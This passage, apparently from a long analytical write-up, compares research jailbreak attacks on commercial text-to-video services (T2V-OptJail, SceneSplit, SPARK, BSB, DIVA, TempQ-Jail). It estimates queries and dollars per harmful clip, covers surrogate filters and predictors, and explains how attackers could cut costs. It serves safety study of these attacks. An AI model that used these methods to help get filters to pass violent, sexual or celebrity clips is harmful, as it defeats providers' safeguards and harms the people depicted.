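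An attacker with many interchangeable requests can limit the cost by giving up early on those that keep failing. Of the 35 requests still unsuccessful after five attempts, only about five can ever succeed. An attacker who wants one particular clip can't switch to another request, and may keep paying for attempts that will never succeed.

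## Attacks that test every candidate on the service itself

An attacker can use each failed clip to write a better prompt for the next attempt. In these attacks, a language model rewrites the prompt, the target service generates a clip from it, and another model scores the clip. The language model then revises the prompt based on the score, and the process repeats until a clip scores well enough or the query budget runs out.

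### Why the score needs a clip

T2V-OptJail, the attack by Liu and colleagues, scores each candidate prompt on four things:

- how closely it keeps the meaning of the original request
- whether it gets past the filters
- what share of the clip's frames resembles the request
- how well a caption of the clip, written by another model, matches the request

The attacker can calculate only the first of these without using the target service. The second requires a submission to it, and the last two require a finished clip.

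Scoring only the text would avoid generating a video for every candidate, but text can be a poor guide to the video. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) adapted QueryFreeAdv, an attack on image generators that changes a prompt until its embedding moves away from the original, without querying the generator. The embeddings moved a long way, but on four open models, a score for how well the video matched the prompt fell by at most 3.3 points from about 80. The distance an embedding moved had almost no correlation with the damage to the video.

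The team's own attacks do far more damage. They make small changes to an ordinary prompt so that the video strays from the prompt's meaning or shows little motion, rather than seeking prohibited content. The attacks score finished videos, so each query requires generating a complete video. One version inserts a word and uses 64 queries per prompt. Another replaces up to three words with synonyms and uses about 22 to 34.

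On ModelScope, one of the open models, inserting a word lowered the match score by 11.9 points with 8 queries, 16.7 with 16, 20.3 with 32 and 25.1 with 64. Each doubling of the budget added only about four or five points. Extra queries on the researchers' own hardware take computing time but have no per-clip fee. At the Veo prices in the previous section, 64 clips with sound would cost about $26 on Veo 3.1 Lite and $205 on Veo 3.1.

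### Twenty rounds of rewriting

In each of T2V-OptJail's 20 rounds, GPT-4o rewrites the current best prompt and adds five slight variants. The attack averages the scores of all six, which favours prompts that still work when the wording changes a little.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on 700 requests from T2VSafetyBench. Open-Sora has no filters, so they added one for prompts and one for finished videos.

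| Target | Benchmark prompts | T2V-OptJail, GPT-4o judge | T2V-OptJail, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 47.7% | 55.9% | 57.6% |
| Luma 1.0 | 32.9% | 43.0% | 46.7% |
| Kling 1.0 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 36.1% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 55.7% | 67.1% | 68.7% |

The first column of results, also scored by the GPT-4o judge, is a baseline that presumably uses the benchmark's prompts as written. The search beat this baseline by only 8 to 11 points, so most of the requests that succeeded might have succeeded without any search.

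The ceiling calculated earlier, 120 submissions per request and 84,000 for all 700 requests, applies to each target separately. If every submission produced a clip, the three commercial services would have generated up to 252,000 clips in total. That seems unlikely for a team that used only part of the benchmark "due to computational costs", but the main text of the paper does not report the actual number. A prompt filter must also have blocked some candidates before a clip was generated.

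The published procedure searches for the prompt with the best score, so it can keep rendering clips after it has produced a harmful one the attacker could use.

The variants account for up to 70,000 of the 84,000 clips. When the team removed them, the success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points on Pika, 5.1 on Luma and 6.0 on Open-Sora, or about 29 to 42 of the 700 requests. If the attack used all 70,000 clips, each extra success would take more than 1,600 of them. An attacker paying for each clip would do better to skip the variants and spend the money on other requests.

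The limit of 20 rounds may also be too high for a paid service. The team chose it based on tests on Open-Sora, where success improved up to about 20 rounds and changed very little after that. They weighed those gains against computing time on an open model, not the price of clips.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a limitation: their method needs feedback from generated videos, which adds to the query budget. They suggest that a free local proxy model or a better search algorithm could reduce the problem, but leave both to future work.

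### Fifteen attempts and a library

SceneSplit, an attack by Lee and colleagues, has a much lower limit of 15 attempts per request (three starts of five attempts each) and stops at the first success. They tested 220 requests, 20 from each of 11 categories. The success rate was 68.6% on Sora 2, 77.2% on Luma Ray2, 78.2% on Veo 2, 78.6% on Kling 1.0 and 84.1% on Hailuo.

These rates look much better than T2V-OptJail's, but the tests used different requests and mostly different models. Lee and colleagues also left out public figures and copyright, and they acknowledge that SceneSplit struggles to reproduce a particular person or character.

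Most of SceneSplit's advantage over the original prompts comes from repeated attempts. On Veo 2, the original prompts succeeded 33.1% of the time and SceneSplit's first attempt succeeded 42.7% of the time. The remaining attempts raised SceneSplit's success rate to 78.2%. The table shows the Veo 2 results in terms of requests. The last column assumes that every unsuccessful request used all available attempts. It gives a range because the successes could have come early or late in each start.

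| Attempts allowed | Requests that succeeded | Added successes | Attempts per added success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 of 220 | 94 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 134 | 40 | 10–13 |
| 10 | 162 | 28 | 11–15 |
| 15 | 172 | 10 | 25–29 |

On Hailuo, the third start added only two successes and took roughly 90 attempts for each. If every attempt rendered a clip, each of these successes would cost about $36 at the Veo 3.1 Lite price and $290 at the Veo 3.1 price.

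Starting again produces more successes than continuing with the same prompt. On Veo 2, raising the limit within a single start from five attempts to eight added only about three successes. Two more starts added 18, even without reusing anything from earlier requests.

Feedback also improved SceneSplit's results. In another test on Veo 2, with five attempts per request, it succeeded on 60.9% of requests when it revised the previous prompt and 46.4% when it wrote a new one each time. If each new prompt had an independent 42.7% chance, five attempts should have succeeded on about 94% of requests. The actual 46.4% suggests that the same requests kept failing, and that new prompts written without feedback do little for them.

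SceneSplit's library of past successes also raised its success rate on Veo 2 from 69.1% to 78.2% and reduced the average number of attempts from 6.22 to 5.54.

The average of 5.54 almost certainly includes failures, although Lee and colleagues do not say so. Given the successes in the table, the successful requests could have averaged at most 4.2 attempts. But they also report an average of 2.50 for a single start, which is too low to include 86 failures at five attempts each. Lee and colleagues may have calculated the two averages differently, so comparing them is unreliable.

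If both library averages include failures, reusing past successes lowered the number of attempts per harmful clip from 9.0 to 7.1. At $3.20 per attempt, the cost per success fell from about $29 to $23. An attacker with few similar requests would save less. Lee and colleagues chose not to fill the library in advance, partly because that would require generating so many videos.

The library reduces the number of clips generated, but the average time per request rose slightly, from 312 to 323 seconds. Writing and searching the summaries takes more time than the avoided attempts would have.

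Equal limits on attempts make comparisons with other attacks fairer. The team gave RPG-RT, an attack designed for image generators, up to 15 modifications per prompt. Its success rate on Veo 2 was 61.8%, compared with 78.2% for SceneSplit. The gap was wider on Sora 2, where RPG-RT reached 34.1% and SceneSplit 68.6%, but RPG-RT was at a disadvantage there because the team had trained it only on Veo 2 to limit the cost of generating videos.

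An attack can cost far more per success in some categories than its average for the service. On Sora 2, SceneSplit succeeded on 19 of 20 requests for violence but only two of 20 for pornography. The 18 failures would have used 270 attempts, so the pornography category averaged at least 136 attempts per success. At $3.20 per attempt, that would be about $435 per harmful clip. Many of those attempts may have failed at the prompt filter, though, and those would cost nothing on a service that charges only for clips.

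### What the limits cost

The next table converts the limits into money and time. It uses Google's prices for eight-second clips with sound, which are $0.40 on Veo 3.1 Lite and $3.20 on Veo 3.1. It assumes that each clip takes one to two minutes to generate, that every attempt produces a clip, and that the provider charges for each one. The results are not estimates of what the researchers paid.

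| | T2V-OptJail, maximum | SceneSplit, maximum | SceneSplit, reported average on Veo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per request | 120 | 15 | 5.54 |
| Cost per request, Lite | $48 | $6 | about $2.20 |
| Cost per request, Veo 3.1 | $384 | $48 | about $18 |
| Time per request, one clip at a time | 2–4 hours | 15–30 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Attempts in the whole test | 84,000 | 3,300 | about 1,220 |
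| Cost of the whole test, Lite | $33,600 | $1,320 | about $490 |
| Cost of the whole test, Veo 3.1 | $268,800 | $10,560 | about $3,900 |
| Time for the whole test, one clip at a time | 1,400–2,800 hours | 55–110 hours | about 20 hours |

The times in the last column come from the team's measured average of 323 seconds per request, or about 58 seconds per attempt.

Sending prompts in parallel would narrow the time difference. T2V-OptJail can submit all six prompts in a round together, so 20 rounds would take 20 to 40 minutes if the service rendered them simultaneously. SceneSplit needs each result before it can revise the prompt, so its 15 attempts would still take 15 to 30 minutes. T2V-OptJail's maximum cost would still be eight times that of SceneSplit.

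A quota of ten API calls a day, like the one some new Gemini API customers reported, would be a bigger obstacle. At that rate, T2V-OptJail could take 12 days on a single request. SceneSplit's whole test on Veo 2 would take about four months at its reported average number of calls per request, even though the attack averaged less than six minutes per request.

### Checking the text first

*SPARK* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, earlier called VEIL, that uses a language model to judge each prompt and discards about 70% of them before they reach the target, to avoid rendering weak candidates. It then scores the clips from the remaining prompts, for up to three rounds, and stops when one passes a threshold.

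The attack averaged from 5.1 video queries per request on Hailuo to 6.2 on Kling. If about 30% of candidates passed the text check, the attack considered roughly 17 to 21 prompts per request. The check avoids the most video generations on services such as Hailuo and Kling, which apparently have no prompt filter. Other services would have refused some of the discarded prompts without making a video.

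In its main test of 700 requests, SPARK succeeded 52% of the time on Pixverse and Seedance, 58% on Kling and 60% on Hailuo. But the query counts come from a smaller test of 210 requests, where it succeeded only 34% of the time on Kling and Seedance, 38% on Pixverse and 48% on Hailuo. Both tests apparently used the same default settings. The 24-point drop on Kling is too large to be due to the smaller sample, and the researchers do not explain it.

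Combining the query counts with the higher success rates would therefore make SPARK seem to need fewer queries than the evidence supports. If we take both figures from the smaller test and assume the averages include failures, SPARK needed about 11 video queries per harmful clip on Hailuo and 18 on Kling.

SPARK succeeds on about 60% of requests with six queries each, compared with 34% for a direct prompt with one. Ying and colleagues call this highly cost-effective, but SPARK takes about ten queries per success and a direct prompt takes about three. An attacker who wants as many harmful clips as possible would therefore do better with direct prompts. SPARK is worth the extra queries only to someone who wants a clip that the direct prompt does not produce.

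More queries did not always help SPARK. With a stricter stopping threshold, the average number of queries on Hailuo rose from 5.1 to 8.1, but success fell from 48% to 14%. The attack presumably treated some harmful clips as failures, or ended up with a worse prompt than one it had already tried. An attacker who kept every harmful clip would not lose successes this way.

Like Liu and colleagues, the team acknowledges the burden of using video feedback and suggests lightweight surrogate models as a way to reduce it.

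### Rewriting once

Some attacks do not use feedback from the target. In *Two Frames Matter*, Chen and colleagues use a language model to rewrite each request as a single prompt. Their published algorithm has no loop that uses the target's response, which implies one submission per request, although they do not state the number. The attack succeeded on 45% of requests on Seedance, 49% on Kling, 52% on Pixverse and 60% on Hailuo.

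Chen and colleagues report that this beats VEIL on all four services, with VEIL at 44% to 48%. That lead disappears against the later SPARK results, which are equal on Pixverse and Hailuo and higher on Kling and Seedance. The two papers share several authors and report identical averages for the other baselines, including the image attack DACA, so the change probably reflects a revised version of VEIL. Even with the later results, on two of the services SPARK needs several clips to do about as well as a single rewritten prompt.

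The next table compares the cost of a harmful clip across the attacks, again at Google's prices.

| Attack and target | Attempts per request | Success rate | Attempts per harmful clip | Cost per harmful clip, Lite / Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompt, Hailuo | 1 | 33% | 3.0 | $1.21 / $9.70 |
| Two Frames Matter, Hailuo | 1 | 60% | 1.7 | $0.67 / $5.33 |
| SPARK, Hailuo | 5.1 | 48% | 10.6 | $4.25 / $34 |
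| SceneSplit, Veo 2 | 5.54 | 78.2% | 7.1 | $2.83 / $23 |
| T2V-OptJail, Pika | up to 120 | 55.9% | up to 215 | up to $86 / $687 |

The tests used different requests, targets and judges, so small differences between their results mean little. Two Frames Matter may also have benefited from its lenient single-frame rule for judging clips. Even so, attacks that use feedback appear to need several times as many queries per harmful clip as rewriting the request once.

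Part of that advantage comes from giving up on every request that fails the first time, so the low number of queries per success is weak evidence of how many queries the remaining requests would need. Those requests may still need the feedback loop, which uses more queries, since SceneSplit gained very little from fresh prompts without feedback.

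## Predicting from the text alone whether a clip is worth requesting

Checking the text of a prompt takes far less computation than rendering a clip from it. If attackers could tell from the wording which prompts would fail, they could skip most of the clips that a search like SceneSplit renders. Three kinds of text-only test might help: the target's own prompt filter, a local moderation model that stands in for it, and a predictor trained on the results of earlier queries.

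The tests cover different steps between the prompt and the delivered clip.

| Test | What it can predict | What it cannot predict | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own prompt filter | Whether this exact wording passes | What the clip will show, and whether the output filter will withhold it | Little for a refusal, a whole clip for an acceptance |
| A local moderation model | Whether a filter of the same general kind would object | The target's own rules and thresholds, or anything about the clip | A fraction of a cent |
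| A predictor trained on past outcomes | The odds of each step, if its training data cover that step | Results on a different service, or the luck of a single clip | A fraction of a cent, after hundreds of queries for training |

### Probing the real filter

The target's own filter is the most accurate test of whether a prompt will pass, and some providers don't charge for refusals. But a prompt that passes normally goes straight to the generator, so an attacker who only wanted to test the wording also has to pay for a clip. If the filter accepts 80% of candidates, testing 40 of them means rendering 32 clips.

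Probing helps most against a strict filter and doesn't help on Hailuo and Kling, which Chen and colleagues list as having no prompt filter. Even a free refusal may count against a daily quota.

An attacker could also collect the filter's decisions and train a local copy on them, as Papernot and colleagues did with an image classifier. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this on the commercial chat systems ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate how each system handles harmful prompts. During training, they repeatedly generated new prompts similar to those on which the copy and the original disagreed most, because these reveal the most about the boundary between what the original allows and what it blocks. They report a rule matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees.

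That price would not apply to video. One of the team's training sets has 3,600 prompts. If a video service accepted half of them, a single pass would produce 1,800 clips and cost $720 on Veo 3.1 Lite with sound or $5,760 on Veo 3.1. At ten requests a day, sending all the prompts would take almost a year. The method also has the chat system grade the copy's answers, which a video generator can't do. A video service reveals only whether it accepted the prompt, perhaps with an error code.

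### A local stand-in for the filter

A ready-made moderation model avoids these costs, but it may not refuse the same prompts as the target. If it accepts a prompt that the target refuses, the attacker wastes one submission. If it rejects a prompt that the target would have accepted, the attacker loses a usable candidate and never finds out. The second error could be worse when the service doesn't charge for refusals.

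BSB, the attack by Peng and colleagues, runs this risk because it scores any candidate that Llama Guard 3 rejects as zero. On a service without a prompt filter, every prompt this rule excludes would have reached the generator. The rule might still help a little if milder wording produces clips that the output filter is less likely to catch. The team did not test BSB without Llama Guard on the commercial services, so the effect is unknown.

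*The Price of Consistency* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well one moderation model predicts another. It presents DIVA, an attack that sends a video service a starting image along with the text. DIVA checks the image with one local filter and the text with another, then submits the best of three candidate pairs. The team also tested the chosen pairs on guards that DIVA had not used for selection. Of these pairs, 83.1% passed the text-based Llama Guard 3, 77.6% passed the image-based LLaVA-Guard, and 73.0% passed Llama Guard 4, which reads both. Each guard therefore rejected between 17% and 27% of the pairs. Some of the rejected pairs may have failed the original filters too, because DIVA submits its best pair even if none of the three passes.

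None of this helps predict what the clip will show. A moderation model classifies prompts by whether they look like harmful requests, but an attacker needs a prompt that doesn't look like one and still produces a harmful clip.

### Up to 90 text simulations for nine clips

BSB, which Peng and colleagues published in July 2026, tries to predict both.

The text search is a Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each point in the tree is a candidate, and each branch leading from it is a rewrite. In one simulation, the search follows a promising path through the tree, adds a new rewrite at the end, scores it, and updates the scores along the path. It chooses the branch with the highest value of

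$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where Q is the branch's estimated value, N is the number of visits to the point it starts from, n is the number of times the search has taken the branch, and c is 1.4. The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely tried. After 20 visits, a branch that averages 0.6 over ten tries gets a total of 1.37, while one that averages 0.4 over two tries gets 2.11 and goes next. If scores run from 0 to 1, the bonus outweighs most differences in score during a search this short, so BSB spreads its effort widely.

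If a candidate passes Llama Guard, a language model guesses what the video would show, without seeing a clip. Half of the candidate's score measures how close this description is to the original request, and the other half is a language model's rating of how harmful the description is.

Each stage runs up to 30 simulations and stops early if three candidates qualify. BSB then has up to three clips rendered and checks them. If one is harmful, the attack ends. Otherwise, the candidate whose clip scored highest becomes the starting point for the next stage. With at most three stages, one request can take up to 90 simulations and nine clips.

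The text work is cheap but not negligible. If each simulation took three calls to a language model, a request would need at most 270 calls. At the Google prices given earlier, those calls would cost about $0.24 with a cheap model and $2.16 with an expensive one, before any charge for hidden reasoning. Nine clips would cost $28.80 on Veo 3.1 and $3.60 on Veo 3.1 Lite, so an attacker who used the expensive language model against Veo 3.1 Lite could spend more than half as much on text as on video.

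The team tested BSB on 700 requests for each of four commercial services.

| Service | Benchmark prompts | SceneSplit | BSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 39.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| Sora 2 | 32.7% | 52.3% | 60.4% |
| Seedance | 36.1% | 51.4% | 61.3% |
| Kling v1 | 35.3% | 56.0% | 64.6% |

BSB leads SceneSplit by 8 to 14 percentage points. BSB does worst on public figures, with success rates from 16% to 36%, and copyright, from 14% to 30%. Peng and colleagues suggest that these requests are harder because the video model has to draw a recognisable face or logo, and it may fail to do so even after the service accepts the prompt. If so, text-only prediction is weak here, because a language model can identify the celebrity a prompt points to but can't predict whether the generator will get the face right.

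DIVA's results support this less than they first appear to. Starting from an image, DIVA succeeded on 45% to 70% of public figure requests and 70% to 90% of copyright requests across three services. But SceneSplit, which uses only text, also did far better in that test, succeeding on 75% of copyright requests on Sora 2, compared with 10% in the BSB test. Most of that difference must come from the judge, the choice of prompts or how each team ran the attack.

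### Why fewer checks led to more clips

Peng and colleagues removed one part of BSB at a time and repeated the test on Veo 3.1.

| Version | Success rate | Average video queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 69.6% | 2.46 |
| No video checks to guide the search | 60.4% | 5.28 |
| Simple step-by-step rewriting instead of tree search | 52.7% | 3.31 |
| No before-and-after structure in the prompt | 45.2% | 2.97 |

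In the second row, removing the video checks more than doubled the number of video queries because the attack could no longer use information from failed clips. In the full attack, a failed clip shows which candidate came closest, and the next text search starts there. The version without checks still has to submit prompts to the target to find out whether any of them works, but it keeps returning to prompts that score well in the text search and fail on video, and each failure uses another query.

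The earlier estimate for the full attack was 6.4 clips per harmful one. Under the same assumptions, the version without checks needs about 11.2, which would raise the cost per harmful clip on Veo 3.1 from about $20 to $36.

The other two rows suggest that the structure of the prompt, which describes what comes before and after the harmful event, accounts for 24 points of BSB's success rate and the tree search for 17. The checks account for only nine, so they do more to save queries than to raise the success rate. More text search would not have replaced the checks. Going beyond 30 simulations brought little extra success, partly because the search used the additional ones on poor branches.

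It is not entirely clear which model rendered the clips used in the checks. Peng and colleagues write that "a fixed video generation model" makes the clips when they explain the method, but in describing the experiments they write that a local vision-language model examines what the target service returned, including refusal messages and black videos. The second description fits better with the rest of the paper, which lists the need for a few video queries as a limitation. "Fixed" may only mean that the model does not change during the attack. But if a separate model rendered the clips, BSB would need further queries to attack the target, and the figure of 2.46 might not measure queries to Veo.

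### Too much selection

Choosing among more candidates can also make an attack worse. DIVA uses no feedback from the target. For each candidate, a vision-language model predicts a caption for the resulting video from the image and text. DIVA then adds up three numbers: 1 if the image passes its filter, 1 if the text passes its filter, and the similarity between the predicted caption and the original request. It submits only the pair with the highest total.

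On 280 requests, this single submission succeeded 77.5% of the time on Grok Imagine, 75.4% on Hailuo 2.3 and 62.1% on Sora 2. That averages 1.3 to 1.6 queries per harmful clip, fewer than for any of the text-only attacks discussed so far. Much of the advantage may come from the image rather than the selection. On Wan, the chosen pair succeeded 65.4% of the time when both halves were text and 73.7% when one half was an image.

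Raising the number of candidates from one to five increased the share of submitted pairs that passed both local filters from 53% to 85%. But success on Wan fell from 74% to 67% when the number rose from three to five. Li and colleagues think the larger pool led DIVA to pick prompts so heavily disguised that the model no longer produced anything harmful.

The scoring rule makes this likely. Passing a filter adds a full point, while the similarity scores of two candidates will rarely differ by more than a few tenths. A bland pair that passes both filters will therefore outscore a more faithful pair that fails either one, and a larger pool is more likely to contain such a bland pair. The predicted captions' similarity to the request did not reflect the falling success rate, staying at about 0.68. In another test on the same model, captions of the actual videos averaged only 0.525. A different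 model wrote those captions, which may explain some of the gap, but the predictions probably overestimated how closely the videos would match the request.

Wan has no filters of its own, so a better chance of passing a filter could not raise the success rate in this experiment. On a service with strict filters, five candidates might still be better than three.

### Learning from past outcomes

A predictor trained on results from the target can learn which prompts produce harmful clips, instead of relying on another model's predictions. Lee, Lee and colleagues used this approach on chatbots, a text generator and an image generator in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023). Their method fits a statistical model to all the results so far, uses it to pick the next prompts, then refits as results come in. In one chatbot test limited to 20,000 queries, it found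 more than three times as many failures as the methods they compared it with.

A budget of 20,000 queries would cost $8,000 with Veo 3.1 Lite and $64,000 with Veo 3.1. The task was also easier in one way, because any harmful output counted and the method could abandon unpromising subjects. An attacker who wants a particular clip has to keep working on the same request.

In the same study, a prompt's offensiveness was a poor predictor of how harmful the resulting exchange would be. The correlation was between 0.24 and 0.46 in four sets of chatbot prompts. Squaring these figures shows that prompt offensiveness accounts for 6% to 21% of the variation in harmfulness in a simple linear model. The link may be weaker still for jailbreaks, because attackers deliberately remove the offensive wording.

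### Ranking 40 candidates for ten queries

TempQ-Jail, which Fang and colleagues published in September 2026, applies the idea to video. For each request, it prepares 40 candidates in four groups of ten: general rewrites, prompts modelled on DACA, prompts modelled on T2V-OptJail, and mixtures. It then ranks them and submits at most the top ten to the target.

A language encoder first turns each candidate into a list of 384 numbers. Five small neural networks, trained on 450 earlier examples, use these to estimate three things: the chance of passing the prompt filter (p), how harmful the clip will look (r), and how well the harm will last through the clip (t). A separate measure, s, gives the similarity between the candidate and the original request. The candidate's value is

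$$U = p\,(0.30\,s + 0.25\,r + 0.25\,t) + 0.10\,u$$

where u measures how much the five networks disagree. This last term gives a slight preference to candidates about which the predictor is unsure.

Suppose candidate A is bland, with p = 0.9, s = 0.8, and r and t both 0.2. Candidate B is riskier, with p = 0.6, s = 0.7, r = 0.8 and t = 0.7. If we ignore disagreement, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.35, so B ranks higher even though the filter is more likely to refuse it. A local moderation model would have ranked A higher.

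TempQ-Jail then adds random noise to each value so that tiny differences do not determine the order. The noise is larger than this seems to require, since at the team's setting B would rank above A only about 61% of the time. The disagreement term is much smaller and can add at most 0.025 if the scores run from 0 to 1.

The target was CogVideoX-5B behind the team's own prompt filter, which ran on GPT-4o mini. Strict success, as defined earlier, requires the harm to last.

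| | Best earlier attack | TempQ-Jail | TempQ-Jail without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success within 5 queries | 44.3% | 48.9% | 42.0% |
| Strict success within 10 queries | 61.4% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| Average queries | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

T2V-OptJail was the best earlier attack at five queries, and DACA was the best at ten. Without its predictions, TempQ-Jail did worse than either, so the wider choice of prompts did not help by itself. The predictions added about seven points at five queries and eight at ten.

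Part of what the predictor learned may simply be to rank general rewrites low. They made up a quarter of the candidates but only 8% of those ranked in the top five. A rule that put general rewrites last might have captured some of the gain without any training, but the team did not report testing one.

TempQ-Jail led on violence, self-harm and pornography, but within five queries it succeeded on only 27% of gore requests, compared with 41% for T2V-OptJail. A quarter of its candidate prompts imitated T2V-OptJail, so the ranking may have placed useful gore prompts too far down the list. The 450 training examples were spread over several kinds of harm, which may have left too few of each to train the predictor well.

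### Where the queries failed

Fang and colleagues also recorded how each query ended. For four of the earlier attacks, most queries passed the prompt filter and then produced a safe video.

| Attack | Passed the filter but gave a safe video |
|---|---|
| DACA | 72.7% |
| SceneSplit | 83.7% |
| Two Frames Matter | 84.0% |
| SPARK | 88.5% |

The filter blocked none of the prompts from Two Frames Matter, but only 2.2% of them led to strict success. A perfect copy of the filter would have passed every prompt, so it would not have saved that attack any queries.

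A perfect copy of the filter would not have helped TempQ-Jail much either. The filter blocked 12.7% of its queries, and 11.0% of all its queries succeeded, so skipping every blocked prompt would have raised its success rate per query only to 12.6%. In this test, predicting what the video would show mattered far more than predicting the filter's decision.

The pattern may be different on commercial services. The team's filter blocked only prompts that described unsafe content directly, and a stricter one would have refused more prompts. Some of the videos may also have been safe because the generator's clips lasted only two seconds, or because the prompt lists were fixed, so SceneSplit and SPARK could not adjust their prompts after a failure.

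### Whether the predictor pays for itself

TempQ-Jail led by only about three of the 70 requests, both at five queries (4.6 points) and at ten (4.0 points). For a sample of this size, the margin of error on a success rate of 65% is about 11 points. Testing the attacks on the same requests makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the team reports no significance test. At a single query, T2V-OptJail was slightly ahead, so an attacker limited to one clip would have gained nothing from the ranking.

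A larger problem is that the budget leaves out the 450 training examples. If each took one query, they add about 6.4 queries per request over 70 requests. That roughly doubles TempQ-Jail's average from 6.3 to 12.7, compared with 6.8 for the best earlier attacks.

One can also estimate the number of submissions per strict success from the reported averages and success rates. In this estimate, a failed request counts as the 10 submissions it used, not as 11.

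| | Submissions per strict success |
|---|---|
| DACA | about 10.4 |
| TempQ-Jail, without training queries | about 9.1 |
| TempQ-Jail, with training queries | about 19 |

The ranking saves about half a query per request, so an attacker would need around 900 requests to save as many queries as the 450 used to train the predictor. At ten queries a day, collecting the training data would take 45 days. By then the provider might have changed the filter or replaced the model, in which case the predictor would need new examples.

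An attacker might not waste all of those queries, though. Someone who wants many clips could train on a record of their ordinary attempts, some of which would produce clips they wanted anyway. The method by Lee, Lee and colleagues learns during the attack in this way.

A predictor might not work as well on a commercial service. The experiment had no output filter, so the predictor never had to estimate whether a harmful clip would reach the user. The team's prompt filter looks mainly for explicit wording, so it is probably easier to predict than one a company designs to resist rewritten prompts.

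### The part that chance decides

A text-only predictor gives the same answer every time it sees the same prompt, but the generator may give a different clip. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, measured how often this changes the outcome on LTX-Video, an open model. They counted a clip as a success if a judge model rated it harmful and a filter that checks sample frames let it through. For 32% of requests, one clip succeeded and another made with a different random seed (the number that determines the starting noise) failed.

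The 32% figure is probably too high for ordinary prompts. The team had used the same two seeds to search for good prompts, and prompts from that search succeeded on only 7.5% of clips with new seeds. At that rate, two clips could differ in outcome for at most 15% of requests. The 32% must therefore come from a set of clips with more successes, most likely because the search had selected them.

Another of the team's results better shows the role of chance. They rendered the original prompts for 52 requests in the benchmark's sequential action category four times each, and 12.5% of the clips succeeded. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, all four clips for a request would agree, and only 12.5% of requests would have any success. If every clip had the same 12.5% chance, about 41% of requests would have at least one success. The actual figure was 32.7%, which is closer to the 41% expected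 from chance alone. With only 52 requests, the margin of error is about 13 points, but even the best possible predictor using only these prompts would have been wrong about many individual clips.

Chance successes can also mislead an attack that learns from its own results. When Cao and colleagues scored their search on the same seed it had used to choose prompts, it appeared to succeed on 46.7% of 60 requests, mostly because it had selected prompts that happened to work on that seed. On four new seeds and 123 requests, the success rate was 7.5% per clip, against 5.3% for the original prompts. Even with four clips per request, the rates were 21.1% and 13.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

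When a service draws new noise for each clip, a prompt can succeed by luck. This makes little difference to an attacker who only wants one clip, because a lucky clip is as useful as any other. It makes a large difference when training a predictor, because many of the prompts recorded as "good" would have succeeded only by chance. TempQ-Jail avoided this problem because Fang and colleagues used a fixed seed. The same predictor would probably be less accurate on a service where the seed varies.

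Clips made from the same request vary less when the request includes a starting image. In the DIVA study, Li and colleagues made ten clips per request on Wan and measured how much the clips' captions differed, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average difference was 0.57 with text alone and 0.27 with a starting image, so an attacker who supplies the first frame has much less variation to predict.

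## Image generators and open video models as surrogates

A surrogate that generates images or video can catch prompts that look promising as text but produce the wrong picture. An image from a fast commercial model costs about two cents, and an open video model such as Wan or CogVideoX can run on the attacker's own hardware, with no quota or account to lose. Liu and colleagues proposed a local proxy for T2V-OptJail but did not test one. Whether such a proxy would help depends on how often a prompt that works on the surrogate also works on the target.

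### Why success might or might not carry over

Image and video generators are trained on similar material, mostly captioned pictures and clips, so an indirect description that produces a certain scene on one model may also produce it on another. Some models also share components. Fang and colleagues describe several video models that researchers made by adding motion layers to an existing image generator. Companies rarely publish their services' components, so an outsider usually can't tell how much a closed service has in common with any open model.

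A prompt that succeeds on a surrogate may still fail on the target for several reasons. The target has filters that the surrogate lacks, or different ones. A still image can't show motion, so an image generator is a poor test of requests whose harm lies in an action or a sequence of events. Li and colleagues also argue that a video made from text alone can drift away from a harmful request toward something harmless. Some services have a language model rewrite each prompt before it reaches the generator. The attacker may never see the rewritten version, so the surrogate and the target may be working from different prompts.

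### How much selection has to help

Let P(T) be the chance that a candidate succeeds on the target if the attacker picks it without testing. Let P(T | S) be the chance for a candidate that has already succeeded on the surrogate. The ratio between them is the lift:

$$L = \frac{P(T \mid S)}{P(T)}$$

A lift of 1 means that the surrogate is useless, however often prompts succeed on it.

Suppose an attacker has 100 candidates, five of which would work on the target. Picking at random takes an average of 20 clips per success. If ten of the 100 succeed on an image generator, and three of those ten would also work on the target, picking only from the ten raises the chance of success from 5% to 30% and reduces the average to 3.3 clips. If the chance rose only to 6%, the attacker would still need an average of 16.7 clips.

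The next table adds the cost of the surrogate, assuming each image costs $0.02 and one candidate in ten passes. As before, an eight-second clip with sound costs $3.20 on Veo 3.1 and $0.40 on Veo 3.1 Lite.

| | Clips per success | Images per success | Total cost, Veo 3.1 | Total cost, Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate, 5% | 20 | 0 | $64 | $8 |
| Good surrogate, 30% | 3.3 | 33 | about $11 | $2 |
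| Weak surrogate, 6% | 16.7 | 167 | about $57 | $10 |

On Veo 3.1, even the weak surrogate saves a little money. On Lite it makes the attack more expensive, because 167 images cost more than the three clips they save. In general, if a target clip costs c, a surrogate test costs c_S, and a share s of candidates passes the test, the surrogate saves money only when

$$c_S < s \times c \times (L - 1)$$

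The share of candidates that pass the surrogate, s, also limits how much filtering can raise the success rate on the target. Even if every candidate that would work on the target passes, P(T | S) can't exceed P(T)/s. If 60% of candidates pass, filtering can raise a 5% chance of success to 8.3% at most. An attacker can get around this limit by scoring the surrogate's output and keeping only the best few candidates, but then each candidate kept requires more surrogate tests.

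Selection also discards some prompts that would have worked on the target. In the example, two of the five such prompts failed on the image generator. This loss matters little to an attacker who can easily write more prompts, but it could matter for a difficult request that few wordings can achieve.

### An image attack with conflicting results

DACA, which Yimo Deng and Huangxun Chen published in 2023, uses language models to describe a forbidden image indirectly. Two teams tried its prompts on video services and got poor results.

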